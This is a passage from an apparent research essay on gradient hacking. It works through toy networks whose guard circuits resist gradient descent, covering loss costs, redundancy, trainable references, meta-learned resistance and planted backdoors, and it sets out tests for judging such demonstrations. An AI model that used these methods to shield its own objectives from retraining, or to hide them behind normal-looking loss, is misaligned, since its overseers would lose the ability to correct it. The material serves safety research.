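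A long delay can still matter. Gao pointed out that developers often stop training large models before they converge, because the compute is better used elsewhere. A model heading toward a harmless minimum could therefore still be harmful when training stops. He also worried that very slow training might make people think the model had reached a minimum. To support a claim of nonconvergent gradient hacking, the designer should say how long the protection lasts and show that it outlasts a realistic training run.

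### What a demonstration should report

The designer should first decide what counts as losing the content, such as the first time it falls below half its original value. The choice matters because content can disappear and return, as it does in the two-weight network when g starts at 5. The main result should be the guard's lifetime divided by that of an unprotected control trained with the same settings. If the content outlasts the experiment, the designer can report only a minimum lifetime.

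The horizon, meaning the total length of training, should be long enough to reveal slow erosion. Reporting it both in steps and in steps multiplied by the learning rate is useful, because a run with many steps can still be short if the learning rate is low. The designer should also report how the guard's weights change, since their trend can help predict when the protection will fail.

Each setting needs runs with many different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. If the content survives in all of 20 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 100 successful runs, the upper limit falls to about 3%. The designer should report the worst run as well as the typical one, since a guard can be stable in most runs and fail badly in others.

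Batch sizes should range from a single example to the whole dataset, and the learning rates should include at least one above the guard's predicted limit. The optimizers should include plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and AdamW. Every combination needs runs with and without weight decay, all using the same guard. If the designer has to adjust the guard for each combination, the report should say so.

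## What protection costs in loss

A guard circuit protects content by making the network's outputs worse when the content changes, so the protection usually raises the loss. The size of that increase helps determine how long the guard lasts. Suppose one trainable weight, s, scales the guard's penalty, P, so the guard adds s × P to the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to s is then P, so training shrinks s faster when the penalty is larger. This is a simple case of Millidge's claim, in his essay for Conjecture, that training adjusts every parameter according to its exact effect on the loss.

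The extra loss from protection also matters because people choose which networks to keep. Gao suggested in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* that practical systems may converge fairly often because researchers are always looking for systems that perform well, and those that don't converge perform badly. In the scenario from Hubinger's 2019 post *Gradient hacking*, the developers have the resources to run their transparency tools only once. But checking the loss throughout training takes almost no resources, and they would probably discard a network with an obviously poor loss before running the tools.

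Without a limit on cost, it is also trivial to resist training, as Payor's all-zero network does by computing nothing.

### The content price and the guard price

The cost of protection has two parts. The content price is the loss from keeping something the task doesn't want. The guard price is the loss from the guard's own penalty. In the two-weight network, each is one term of the loss:

L = a²/2 + g²(a − 1)²/2

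At g = 3, a settles at 0.9. The content term adds 0.81/2 = 0.405 to the loss, and the guard term adds 9 × 0.01/2 = 0.045. The total loss is 0.45, whereas the unprotected control reaches zero.

Strengthening the guard raises the content price slightly but lowers the guard price. At g = 10, the content price is 0.490 and the guard price is only 0.0049, because the guard lets a move so little that its own output is almost correct. The total cost has risen by 10%, but the content now takes about 2,600 time units to fall to half instead of 29. For a reasonably strong guard in this network, the lifetime is roughly

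lifetime ≈ (1 / (4 × guard price))²

so halving the guard price makes the content last four times as long.

As the guard fails, the loss due to the guard also rises while the total loss falls. By the time a has fallen to 0.5, the loss due to the guard has risen from 0.045 to 0.125, and the total loss has fallen from 0.45 to 0.25. An experimenter who watched only the total would see what looked like ordinary training progress.

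In his 2022 post *Gradient hacking*, Ngo describes a similar competition. When a model deliberately does worse than it could, he expects gradient descent to change both the weights the hacking targets and the weights behind the decision to hack. He thinks the first effect might be much larger if the decision came from high-level reasoning and knowledge of the world, since the weights responsible for those might be robust. In the two-weight network at g = 3, the guard pushes a back with a force of 0.9, while training reduces g with a force of 0.03. The push on the content is 30 times as strong as the push on the guard, which is why the guard works for a while.

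A commenter on *Thoughts on gradient hacking* thought that redundancy, which also came up under Gao's post, might let a network fail deliberately without weakening the logic that protects its trait. The network would have two pieces of logic, each of which would make it fail if training changed the trait too much. Someone replied that training would change whatever made the two pieces fire together. The commenter suggested that both could read the same activation, and the reply was that training would then reduce the weights that compute it.

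A simple formula shows what the redundancy achieves. Let p and q, each between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the two pieces make the network fail, and let the total failure be

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The slope for p is 1 − q, and the slope for q is 1 − p. When both pieces of the guard fire fully, p and q are 1 and neither receives a gradient, so the failure puts no training pressure on the guard. But the guard can push the content back only through p and q, so the content receives no push either. If p and q are both 0.5, the guard can push the content, but training also acts on both pieces of the guard. Redundancy therefore cannot shield the guard from training pressure without weakening its push on the content.

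### Why the content price must be above zero

When the guard is strong, almost all of the added loss comes from the content it protects. A designer who wants a demonstration that adds little loss will therefore choose content that hardly affects the task. But if the content has no effect on the task at all, training doesn't push to change it. For instance, if the trainer stops scoring the first output of the two-weight network, *a* stays at 1 with or without the guard. Gao's digit classifier with a hidden response to the solution of RSA-2048 has the same problem, because the training data never trigger the response.

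The cost must therefore be low but above zero, and the unprotected control must visibly lose the content during the experiment.

Hubinger's near-perfect network is an awkward case because its loss puts almost no pressure on its objective. A designer could still study it by showing that gradient noise or weight decay removes the content from the control but not from the guarded network. This would be evidence that the guarded network resists drift, which is a weaker claim than that it resists training pressure.

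In other cases, the protected behavior itself can't have a low loss. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers developers who suspect that a model is hiding a dangerous capability. They fine-tune it on questions with correct answers and then test it on similar questions. A model that kept giving poor answers throughout this process would have a high loss on the fine-tuning data, because those data test the capability it is hiding. It would be unreasonable to reject such a demonstration because of that loss. The designer should instead show that the mechanism protecting the behavior adds little loss of its own and that the model still performs well on unrelated tasks.

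### How cheaper content lasts longer

To make the content cheaper in the two-weight network, multiply the task term by a number k:

L = k × a²/2 + g²(a − 1)²/2

A k of 0.1 could mean, for example, that only one training example in ten scores the first output. The balance value of a is now

a = g² / (k + g²)

and the time that a takes to reach 0.5 from g = 3, assuming that it keeps up with the balance point, is

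time = ln(3/√k) + (9 − k)/k + (81 − k²)/(4k²)

In the control, a takes ln 2/k time units to halve.

| k | Content price at g = 3 | Guard price at g = 3 | Time to half with guard | Time to half in control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 29 | 0.69 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.00054 | 2,100 | 6.9 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0000055 | 203,000 | 69 | 2,900 |

When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the total loss added by protection drops from 0.45 to about 0.05, and the protected content lasts over 70 times as long as before. The unprotected content lasts only ten times as long, so the guard's advantage over the control rises from 42-fold to about 300-fold.

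The advantage grows because the slope for g is g × (a − 1)², so the guard erodes in proportion to the square of a's displacement from 1. With k = 1, training moves a to 0.9, a displacement of 0.1. With k = 0.1, it moves a only to 0.989, a displacement of 0.011. That displacement is about nine times smaller, so the guard erodes about 83 times more slowly at first.

A designer could inflate the calculated advantage by making k tiny. At k = 0.000001, the advantage would be in the tens of millions, but the control would take about 693,000 time units to lose half its content. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 69 million steps, and in any shorter experiment both networks would appear to keep the content. A high calculated advantage is therefore meaningless unless the control loses its content within the run.

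Weight decay can also reverse the relation between the loss the content adds and the protection it gets. With a decay of 0.01 on g, the same balance calculation gives a lifetime of about 20 time units at k = 1 and 117 at k = 0.1. The guard's advantage over the control falls from 29-fold to 17-fold as the content adds less loss, because decay removes the guard at about the same rate however weak the training pressure is.

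A total increase in loss of 0.05 is also hard to judge without knowing how much the network could have improved. The two-weight network can improve only its first output, and at k = 0.1 it fails to make about 99% of that possible improvement. Suppose the network also has an unrelated task, on which the best constant answer has a loss of 1 and a good network has a loss of zero. Keeping the content then sacrifices about 5% of the total possible improvement at k = 0.1, and 30% at k = 1. A demonstration needs an unrelated task like this, because otherwise the increase in loss may be small only because the designer multiplied the loss by a small number.

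### Barnett's coupling argument

Peter Barnett argued that a gradient hacker can last only if it is strongly coupled to the network's general ability, meaning that removing it would also damage that ability. If the same underlying ability makes the network good at its task and able to gradient hack, any small step that weakens the hacking also makes the network worse at the task, so gradient descent won't take it. If a separate part does the hacking, training can remove that part and keep the rest. Barnett compared the first case to a mental disorder caused by the basic structure of the brain, which surgery can't correct without incapacitating the patient, and the second to one caused by a tumour that a surgeon can remove.

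Barnett also considered tying a separate hacking module to the useful computation. Wherever the network needs the number 2, it could use the sum of the hacking weights divided by a constant chosen to make the result 2. Changing those weights would then spoil the useful computation. But he expected training to eventually replace the expression with a plain 2, because it tends towards simpler solutions, and then to remove the module.

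Gao described a related difficulty in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*. He thought the rest of the network was unlikely to have much use for the enforcement mechanism's output, so it would be hard to preserve the mechanism by making something else depend on it.

The two-weight network can illustrate Barnett's argument if its guard weight also does useful work. Set k back to 1 and add a third output, equal to g, with a target of 3. The loss becomes

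L = a²/2 + g²(a − 1)²/2 + (g − 3)²/2

With the coupling, training can no longer weaken the guard without making the third output worse, so the guard now prevents the loss of the content instead of only delaying it. In continuous training from a = 1 and g = 3, g settles at about 2.97 and a at about 0.90, and both stay there indefinitely. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 on g lowers it only to about 2.94.

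Adding a trainable connection, h, between g and the guard's output makes the second output h × g × (a − 1), with h starting at 1. Training can then remove the guard by reducing h while leaving g close to 3, which does no harm to the third output. The content falls to half in a little over four time units, compared with 29 without any coupling. The permanent version depended on the designer's wiring, which gave training no way to separate the guard from the useful work.

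In the version with the shared weight, the lowest loss any setting of the weights can achieve is about 0.45. The network would therefore fail the suboptimality condition in *Challenge: construct a Gradient Hacker*, which requires a better setting to exist. With the extra connection, the network can reach zero loss. An experimenter who compares the protected network only with others of exactly the same architecture could conclude that the protection added no loss.

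### Guarded content and useful content

Content tied to a network's general ability may survive because a guard protects it or because the task needs it. If every small change to the content made the network worse at its task, ordinary training would preserve it and a guard would have nothing to resist. Barnett's argument doesn't require the task to need the content, because he ties general ability to the capacity to gradient hack, so the guard can be useful to the task even when the content isn't.

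An ablation can distinguish the two explanations if it removes only the path from the guard's comparison to the output and leaves intact any other work the guard's weights do. In the version with the shared weight, this means disconnecting g from the second output but not from the third. When training continues, a halves in 0.69 time units, the third output remains correct and the total loss falls from 0.45 towards zero, which shows that the guard was preserving content the task did not need.

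If the content were useful, removing the same path would have little effect. For example, a would stay at 1 if the target for the first output were 1 instead of 0. The experimenter can also check this before any retraining by removing the guard's path and changing the content by hand. Lowering a from 0.9 to 0 reduces the loss by 0.405 if the target is 0, but raises it if the target is 1.

The test is harder to apply when no separate path exists. Barnett considered strongly coupled gradient hackers the most plausible kind. He thought no single part of such a network would do the hacking, so an ablation that removed the hacking would also damage the network's general ability. If the content then disappeared, the experimenter couldn't tell whether it had lost its protection or stopped being useful. Barnett concluded that strong coupling makes simple toy models of gradient hacking very difficult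 to design, because the network would first need some general ability.

### How to report the cost

None of the sources discussed here gives a numerical threshold for how much extra loss is acceptable. Larsen and Kwa require only that some other setting has a lower loss, and Ngo's definition does not limit the loss. The 0.1 in Gao's example of two minima is only an illustration, but it shows how an average can hide a serious failure. If the network's best outputs have zero loss and the dangerous 1% account for the whole 0.1, the dangerous outputs have an average loss of 10. A designer should therefore report the loss on the examples where the content or the guard acts, as well as the overall average.

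There is no agreed threshold, but one reasonable standard is the variation between ordinary training runs. If networks trained from different seeds usually finish with losses between 0.20 and 0.24, a trainer would have no obvious reason to discard a protected network that finished at 0.23, but would notice one that finished at 0.40. The designer should choose the standard before running the experiment.

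The report should compare the protected network's loss with that of the unprotected control and that of the best network found. The search for the best network should include networks of similar size in which the guard's weights can be separated from any useful computation. Wherever the design allows, the report should give the loss added by the protected content separately from the loss added by the guard, and track both throughout training. It should also give the training pressure at the start, measured as the gradient on the content with the guard's path removed. In the two-weight network this gradient equals k, so readers could see whether the designer had made the test easy.

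A plot of lifetime against added loss would have one curve for each level of training pressure, with the strength of the guard varying along the curve and the control's lifetime marked for comparison. For the two-weight network at k = 1, the lifetime would be 29 time units at a total added loss of 0.45 and 2,600 at 0.495. The curve would then rise almost vertically as the added loss approached 0.5, until step size and weight decay limited it.

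## Protecting content the designer did not hard-code

In every version of the two-weight network so far, the guard has compared a with the number 1, which the designer built into the wiring and training can't change. The network therefore shows only that a designer's constant can withstand training pressure for a while. In the scenarios that worry researchers, the network instead learns the unwanted objective during training and then has to preserve it.

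### A reference value that training can change

To see how much the constant matters, replace it with a third weight, r, which training updates like the others:

L = a²/2 + g²(a − r)²/2

The slopes are now

slope for a = a + g²(a − r)

slope for r = −g²(a − r)

slope for g = g(a − r)²

Suppose training starts from a = r = 1 and g = 3. The task pulls a down, and the guard pulls it back towards r. But the guard also pulls r towards a with equal force. The guard's two forces cancel in the sum a + r, which falls as fast as it would without a guard. Because the guard keeps the two weights close together, each falls at about half the speed of the unprotected control.

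| Reference value | Time for a to halve, g = 3 | Time for a to halve, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Constant 1 in the wiring | 29 | 2,600 |
| Trainable weight r | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A stronger guard doesn't help, because it only ties the two weights together more tightly. The content lasts at most about twice as long as in the control, however large g is.

The guard stays almost intact. By the time a has halved, g has fallen only to about 2.99, because the gap between a and r never exceeds about 0.06. An experimenter who tracked g would therefore not notice that a had already moved, whereas with the constant reference, the guard's weakening gave warning that the content would eventually be lost.

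### The regress

The designer could add another weight to guard r, but training can change that one too. If all the guards are strong, three weights sink together at a third of the original speed, four at a quarter, and so on. Each extra reference makes the content last about 0.69 time units longer. Matching the 29 units that a single constant provides would take about 41 references.

These guards penalise only disagreement between the stored numbers, so the penalty is zero whenever the numbers agree, whatever their shared value. Training can therefore move the network from a = r = 1 to a = r = 0 without the guard opposing the overall change. To hold a particular value, the network needs something that does not change along with the stored numbers.

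A feedforward network has few places to store a record of content that its designer did not hard-code. Only its weights carry over from one example to the next, and gradient descent can change any weight that affects the output. Plain gradient descent has no memory either, as Millidge's essay for Conjecture points out, so the training process doesn't store the old content.

A commenter on *A toy model of gradient hacking* ran into a version of this regress while considering how a network might monitor its own weights. In a feedforward network, later layers could perhaps estimate a weighted sum of the weights in earlier layers, but nothing would detect changes that training made to the later layers. The commenter thought a recurrent network, which uses the same layers repeatedly, might learn to estimate a sum of all its weights. Even then, it would need to store the correct sum somewhere to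 notice a change.

Storing the reference differently can slow the slide. Suppose the network computes the reference as 0.1 × w, with w = 10. The slope for w is a tenth of the slope for r, and each change in w moves the reference by only a tenth as much, so the reference moves 100 times more slowly. With g = 3, a now takes about 36 time units to halve. This is slightly longer than with the constant, because the fall in the reference reduces the guard's error, so g shrinks more slowly.

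*Programmatic backdoors*, a post about networks that use SGD to write chosen information into their own weights, describes this scaling as a way to imitate a stop-gradient, since it makes a trainable reference behave almost like a frozen one. A designer who relies on the scaling should report it, because calling the reference "trainable" would otherwise overstate how exposed it was. The scaling does not protect against weight decay, which removes the same fraction of a large weight as of a small one.

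### Taking the reference from the training data

Gradient descent does not change the training data, so a network might compute its reference from each example instead of storing it. The design in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* takes this approach. It has the following parts, where x is an example from the trainer's dataset:

1. An honest subnetwork, h, receives x and does the trainer's task.
2. Two functions, f and g, turn x into a question f(x) and an answer g(x). (This g is Gao's name for a function and has nothing to do with the guard weight.)
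3. A malicious subnetwork, m, receives the question and tries to produce the answer.
4. A second loss function measures how far m(f(x)) is from g(x).
5. An enforcement mechanism distorts the output of h, and the distortion increases with this second loss.

Gao's example is a model trained to classify scientific papers. The function f could pick out the body of each paper and g its abstract. The subnetwork m would then have to learn to summarise papers, although the trainer only asked for a classification.

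This example counters the objection that a network which makes its own training pairs can learn only what it already knows, because finding an abstract in a paper is much easier than writing one. Gao also didn't think that having to take the pairs from the trainer's data was much of a limitation, at least for large language models, whose training data is the internet.

Only h and m learn. The functions f and g, the second loss and the enforcement mechanism must stay fixed. The designer could put f and g behind a stop-gradient, but not the second loss or the enforcement mechanism, because m learns from gradients that pass through them. The training code can keep the weights of those two parts fixed by excluding them from the update, but then the protection is architectural and the network fails the first test.

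If g is trainable, training can reduce the enforcement penalty by changing g as well as m. For example, let x always be 1, let f pass it on unchanged, let m multiply it by u, and let g multiply it by s. Suppose the enforcement mechanism adds (u − s)²/2 to the loss. At the start u = 0 and s = 1, so m has learned nothing and the right answer is 1. Training raises u and lowers s at the same speed until both equal 0.5. The penalty is then zero, but m outputs 0.5 instead of the original right answer, 1.

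If learning is harder than changing the exercise, the result is worse. When u changes 100 times more slowly than s, the two meet at about 0.01. Gao's example is probably closer to this case, because writing good summaries is difficult and picking out something easier than the abstract probably isn't.

In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao concluded that the difficulty of stopping this drift in an ordinary architecture was fundamental. He had hoped that a clever way of shielding weights would stop it.

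The design would still go further than a constant reference if somebody could make it work. The designer would specify how to make the exercises but not how to solve them, so the network would have learned the contents of m. But the designer would still have chosen the objective. Researchers should state whether their demonstration is meant to protect the learned contents or the objective.

### Storing the reference where the task needs it

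The network could also keep its reference in a weight that the task already holds in place. In the three-weight network, the designer can add another output, equal to r, with a target of 1:

L = a²/2 + g²(a − r)²/2 + p(r − 1)²/2

Here p is the importance of the new output. With p = 1 and g = 3, the task pushes r up about as hard as it pushes a down, and the two weights settle near the middle. The content falls below half after about 2.9 time units. With p = 10, a first settles at about 0.83 and takes about 34 time units to reach half. A reference that the task depends on heavily therefore protects the content nearly as well as a constant does.

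But this reference can hold only a number that the task requires. If the designer sets both a and r to 0.4, training moves r back towards 1, and the guard moves a with it. If the trainer later changes the target for r from 1 to 0.4, the supposedly protected value in a changes too. The guard copies a value from one part of the task into another part where it is unwanted. That could be harmful, and it needs no constant in the guard, but it does not let the network keep content of its own.

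### Redundant copies

Another idea is to keep two copies of the content and make the network fail if they differ. In a sense, the three-weight network already does this, since r is a copy of a.

Gradient descent changes both copies of the content together. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* explains that the idea is tempting because the copies would protect the content from a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the versions that perform well. A random change is very unlikely to alter both copies in the same way, so almost every change to the content would ruin the network, and the algorithm would discard it.

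For example, suppose the content is stored as two copies, both equal to 1, and the output is their average. The task requires an output of 0, and a penalty of any size applies to a difference between the copies. Each copy receives half the gradient, so at a learning rate of 0.1, both fall to 0.95 after one step. They are still equal, so the penalty is still zero. In continuous training, both copies halve in 1.4 time units, as the trainable reference does, even if the penalty is made a million times larger.

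This relies on the two copies having matching weights. Suppose each copy computes its value as a product, 1 × 1 in one and 2 × 0.5 in the other. After the same training step, the products are about 0.90 and 0.79. A network with a severe penalty for disagreement would now fail badly, but both copies have already changed, so the failure comes too late to protect the original value.

Gao's proof, mentioned under the fourth test, rules out blocking the gradient completely, because a combining function C that sends no gradient to agreeing copies must be constant wherever they agree. For example, the guard term in the three-weight network is zero whenever a = r, so it can penalize disagreement but gives the rest of the network no information about the shared value.

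The proof assumes that C is continuous and is differentiable except at a countable set of points. Gao chose this condition partly to include rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which has a single corner. But with two inputs, a ReLU network can have corners along a whole line, which is an uncountable set. For example, max(x, y) equals y + ReLU(x − y) and has a corner wherever x = y. A participant in the discussion raised min(x, y), which has corners along the same line.

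The proof doesn't cover these functions, but they still don't protect the content. Suppose the output is the larger of two copies, x and y, both equal to 1, and the target is 0. Lowering only one copy would not change the output, but training software still has to assign some slope to the corner where the copies are equal. It normally treats a rectified unit as flat at zero, so at a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers y to 0.9. Now x is larger, so the second step lowers x to 0.9. The steps keep alternating between the copies, and the output falls below half after 14 steps instead of 7, so redundancy has again only doubled the content's lifetime.

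The commenter who proposed redundancy replied that Gao had misunderstood the idea. It did not involve a dedicated combiner, because gradient descent would remove one. Instead, the network would depend on two different computations for its ordinary task. An animal classifier, for instance, might work out how many legs an animal has and how large it is. Each computation would contain a piece of malicious logic that made it fail under the same condition. As in the original proposal, neither piece would receive much gradient, because the other would still spoil the answer.

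Gao's side replied that if changing either of two weights has no effect on a differentiable loss, then changing both has no effect either, but this is true only of infinitesimal changes. In the earlier formula for two redundant pieces with strengths p and q, neither strength receives a gradient when both are 1, yet reducing both to zero ends the failure. The commenter was therefore right that gradient descent can miss an improvement that requires a large joint change, and Gao's proof about agreeing copies doesn't apply to this version.

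The remaining method can protect the logic that makes the network fail, but not a record of the original objective. The two pieces still need that record if they are supposed to fire when the network's objective changes, and training can alter it. Weight decay also weakens the protection of the failure logic. Once decay has reduced both p and q to 0.9, each receives a tenth of the full gradient.

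### Memory the network can write and then close

In the three-weight network, unlike the constant version, the guard can acquire a reference that nobody typed in. Suppose the trainer first sets the target for a at 0.7, and both a and r start from 0. After ten time units, both are at about 0.695. But when the trainer changes the target back to 0, both weights fall, halving in 1.4 units. The reference can learn new content and lose old content because it is free to change, so to keep what it has learned, the network must let the reference change at first and then stop it from changing.

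Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, designed networks that can protect content the designer did not hard-code. Each network runs an efficient learning algorithm and uses SGD to write to its memory. Abbe and Sandon built these networks to prove that SGD, applied to a suitable starting network, can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, not to study gradient hacking.

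Each memory component stores one bit as the sign of a weight and has two control units. When both output 2, they cancel the signal along the paths through the component, and no gradient reaches the stored weight. To change the bit, the network sets one of the controls to 0. If the network's answer to that example is wrong, the resulting update reverses the sign of the stored weight, provided the learning rate is exactly right.

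The part of the network that decides which bits to change also has to survive training. Abbe and Sandon gave its units an activation function that stays constant at 2 or −2 for large inputs, so its slope there is zero. As long as the inputs stay in that range, SGD never changes the weights that produce them.

These networks avoid the regress because they don't compare the memory with anything. They close the path the gradient would take, and their own computation determines when it opens. The memory can hold any string of bits, so Abbe and Sandon did not have to design it for particular content. However, much of the protection comes from the flat activation function, which is part of the architecture.

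Abbe and Sandon's construction is also far from a practical network. The noiseless version needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory components, although they note that a different activation function would reduce this minimum to around 1,000. Noise is a more serious problem. If the signal in a closed component is not exactly zero, the stored weight can drift, and the drift can accelerate as it grows. They fixed this by making the activation function output exactly zero for small inputs. Rewriting a bit also tends to magnify any errors in the weights, so the noise-tolerant version writes each bit only once, and it still tolerates only a small total amount of noise.

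A gradient hacker that only had to keep its first objective would need to write it only once. But it would have to do so at the right time, and in these networks the designer determines the timing.

### How much the designer supplied

Demonstrations can differ greatly in how much of the protected content the designer supplied. The table below lists the main possibilities, ordered from the most supplied to the least.

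| Source of the reference or content | Example | What its survival would show |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in the wiring | The two-weight network's 1 | The designer's constant can resist training pressure |
| Weight that the training code freezes | Gao's f and g, if the code never updates them | The guard can use different references, but only while the code preserves them |
| Trainable weight that the designer sets by hand | r = 1 in the three-weight network | The network can preserve a chosen value when training can reach every part of it |
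| Content from earlier training | A value of 0.7 learned before the target changes to 0 | The network can keep something training taught it |
| Content the network arrived at itself | A way of summarising papers that m discovers | The network can keep something nobody chose |

John Wentworth suggests in *Challenge* that the designer could hard-code the parameters of the gradient-estimating layer. That proposal belongs in the first row. Meta-learning, as in Pope's network, can produce weights that no person would have thought of, but a person still chose the output those weights protect.

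A demonstration can also combine sources, as when the content comes from earlier training but the reference is a constant that matches it. The designer should therefore grade the two separately and base the overall claim on whichever the designer contributed more to. Saying that a network kept what it had learned would be misleading if someone had read the learned value and typed it into the guard.

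A trainable weight set by hand seems a reasonable minimum for the fourth test, provided the same guard also protects values its designer did not have in mind. Learned content would be stronger evidence, because the network would also have to set its own reference. The final row is closest to the original worry, but it is hard to test because the experimenter must first find out what the network learned.

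### The content-swap test

To check whether a guard can protect more than one thing, an experimenter can fix its design and then vary the content it protects. The designer first publishes the architecture, the guard's starting weights and the training settings. Someone else, or a random number generator, then chooses the contents. The experimenter loads each one by the same procedure, without adjusting the guard, and trains the protected network and an unprotected control. The guard's weights remain trainable throughout.

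The main result is the share of contents that persist, but this number can be misleading on its own. Suppose the experimenter draws random values of a between −1 and 1, trains for ten time units with g = 3, and counts a value as persisting if it ends within 0.1 of where it started. The results for the example networks would be roughly as follows.

| Network | Share that persists | Slope of final value against loaded value |
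|---|---|---|
| Unprotected control | 10% | 0 |
| Constant 1 as the reference | 10% | 0.1 |
| Trainable reference, loaded with the content | 10% | 0.01 |
| Frozen reference, loaded with the content | 86% | 0.9 |

The control and the trainable reference both keep values that were already close to 0. The network with the constant reference moves values near the top of the range to about 0.875, so it appears to preserve values that started near there. None of the three preserves content in general. The experimenter should therefore leave out contents that the control keeps, and plot the final values against the loaded ones. If a guard preserves whatever it receives, the slope will be close to 1.

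The frozen reference scores well because the training code preserves each value. A high score shows that a guard is general, but not that the network can store its own reference, so the report should give the grade of designer input and how the reference got its value alongside the score. Loading the content into a and r together is reasonable for a guard with a hand-set reference. For a claim about learned content, the experimenter should load the content by ordinary training and let the network set r itself.

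Loading content by training can expose a problem before the protection phase begins. If the trainer tries to train a = 0.4 into the network with the constant reference, the guard counteracts this too, and a settles at 0.94. Such a guard prevents the network from learning the content it is later supposed to keep.

In a larger toy network, the content might be ten numbers or a list of responses to particular inputs. Random contents help reveal guards that check only a summary. If a guard compares the sum of ten weights with a reference, training can change the individual weights while their sum stays the same. The experimenter might miss this by testing only a few orderly contents, such as ten equal numbers under equal pressure, because those numbers would move together and any change would show up in the sum.

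The experimenter should also judge persistence by what the network does with the content, as Stephen Fowler's objection to a single end point in weight space implies. If the content is a list of responses, the experimenter should measure how many remain correct, since the weights behind them may change harmlessly. The report should include the contents that failed, because comparing them with the survivors may reveal a constant the designer overlooked, for example if every survivor lies close to one value.

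## How existing networks score on the four tests

Several people have trained or built networks that they hoped would resist gradient descent. None of them had the four tests in mind, so many of the relevant measurements do not exist. A short calculation can sometimes replace a missing measurement.

### A digit classifier with a planted mistake

A commenter on Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* had tried something similar about a year and a half before commenting. They trained a network to classify MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, but to misread every 3 as an 8. They also trained it to have zero gradients on images of 3s and 8s. They hoped the mistake would persist through later fine-tuning on correctly labelled digits because the gradients for fixing it would be tiny.

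It did not persist under fine-tuning, which repaired the network. The commenter gave no figures, warned that some details might be slightly wrong, and said they had not tried very hard to make it work.

One reason for the failure is that a confident mistake produces a large gradient in the output layer. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for each output's bias is the probability the network assigns to that digit, minus 1 if the digit is correct. If the network sees a 3 and gives 8 a probability of 0.99 and 3 a probability of 0.01, the gradients for the two biases are 0.99 and −0.99. The biases feed straight into the output, so no setting of the earlier weights can block these gradients.

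At best, the commenter's network would have had last hidden units that all output zero on 3s and 8s. Only the biases would then determine which of the two digits it predicted, and only they would receive gradients from those images. If each digit made up a tenth of the data and the learning rate were 0.1, the probability the network gave to 8 would fall from 0.99 to 0.6 in about 320 steps and continue towards 0.5. At 0.5, the network would give 3 and 8 equal probability on images of either digit, which is not the mistake the commenter planted.

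Training on 1s and 7s also moves the weights that all the digits share, so a gradient that is zero at the starting weights may not stay zero. Suppose the slope that would fix the mistake equals the distance from the starting weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step then increases that distance by 10%, and a distance of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 73 steps.

The network had no guard circuit, and ordinary fine-tuning removed its content, so it fails the first two tests. The commenter did not report its loss, but a network that misreads every 3 gets about a tenth of the digits wrong. They tried only one mistake, which they chose themselves.

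### Pope's meta-learned network

The digit experiment made gradients small at one setting of the weights. Pope instead optimised the result of a whole retraining run. An outer loop adjusted the starting weights of a four-layer network so that it would keep outputting 1 while training pushed it towards sin(x). The outer loss also included the network's output before retraining, which discouraged starting weights that gave outputs far from 1. The outer training was erratic, with losses sometimes reaching the hundreds of thousands, and Pope later found that a smaller outer learning rate helped.

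Gao had suggested that the batch normalisation layers might have silenced the network's rectified units. Each of these layers rescales its inputs, multiplies them by a trainable number and adds another. If the added number is negative enough, it can silence every unit that follows. Pope examined the activations and confirmed that the units were silent, but he did not attribute this to changes in the batch normalisation layers. He only observed the units, and did not report reviving them to see whether the network could then learn the sine curve.

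The saturation explains why some of Pope's other checks revealed little. A weight with a gradient of zero does not move at any learning rate, so raising the rate 10,000-fold could not help. He also tried resilient backpropagation, an optimizer that adapts each weight's step size using the signs of its gradients, but a gradient of zero has no sign, so those weights still would not move. The penalty on large weights was a more informative check because it shrinks weights that receive no other gradient, but it did not free the network either.

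In Gao's hand-built version of the trick, a silent unit can withstand weight decay. He suggested a multiplier of 0.00001 and an added number of −0.01. The unit would produce an output only if its rescaled input exceeded 1,000, but with Pope's batches of 1,024 examples, no rescaled input can exceed about 32. Weight decay shrinks the multiplier and the added number by the same fraction at every step, so the threshold stays at 1,000.

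But Pope wanted to protect an output of 1, and the network's output stayed the same across inputs while its value drifted. Because the last hidden units output zero, the network's output equals the final bias. Pope trained on absolute error, so while the bias is above every value of sin(x), its gradient is exactly 1. At his learning rate of 0.01, the bias falls by 0.01 per step, which takes it from 1.68 to 0.98 in 70 steps and accounts for the drift he reported.

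The bias keeps falling after that. If the training inputs cover whole cycles of the sine curve, the bias reaches 0.5 after about 165 steps and approaches zero, where Gao predicted it would settle. At the learning rate 10,000 times higher, each step changes the bias by 100, so it would alternate between 1.68 and −98.32. The network fails to learn the sine curve in all these cases, but its output stays near 1 only in runs with about the same length and learning rate as those the outer loop simulated.

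The loss of accuracy is also as large as it could reasonably be. A constant output of 1 has an average error of 1 on sin(x), and the best constant, zero, has an average error of about 0.64. An ordinary network can bring the error close to zero.

Gwern Branwen asked in the comments whether the network could learn any other function or was frozen. Gao expected the method to work only for constants, and Pope agreed after checking the activations. Pope then started a second experiment with the functions reversed, in which a network that outputs sin(x) would resist retraining to output 1. That would have been a much better test, since a network with silent units cannot output a sine curve. Pope did not post any results in the thread, though another reader later asked for them.

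### Three copies and a majority vote

A stronger claim of resistance comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the classifier's answer by slightly altering an application. The bank might try to disrupt any backdoor by training the classifier a little more, so the company wants one that survives this extra training.

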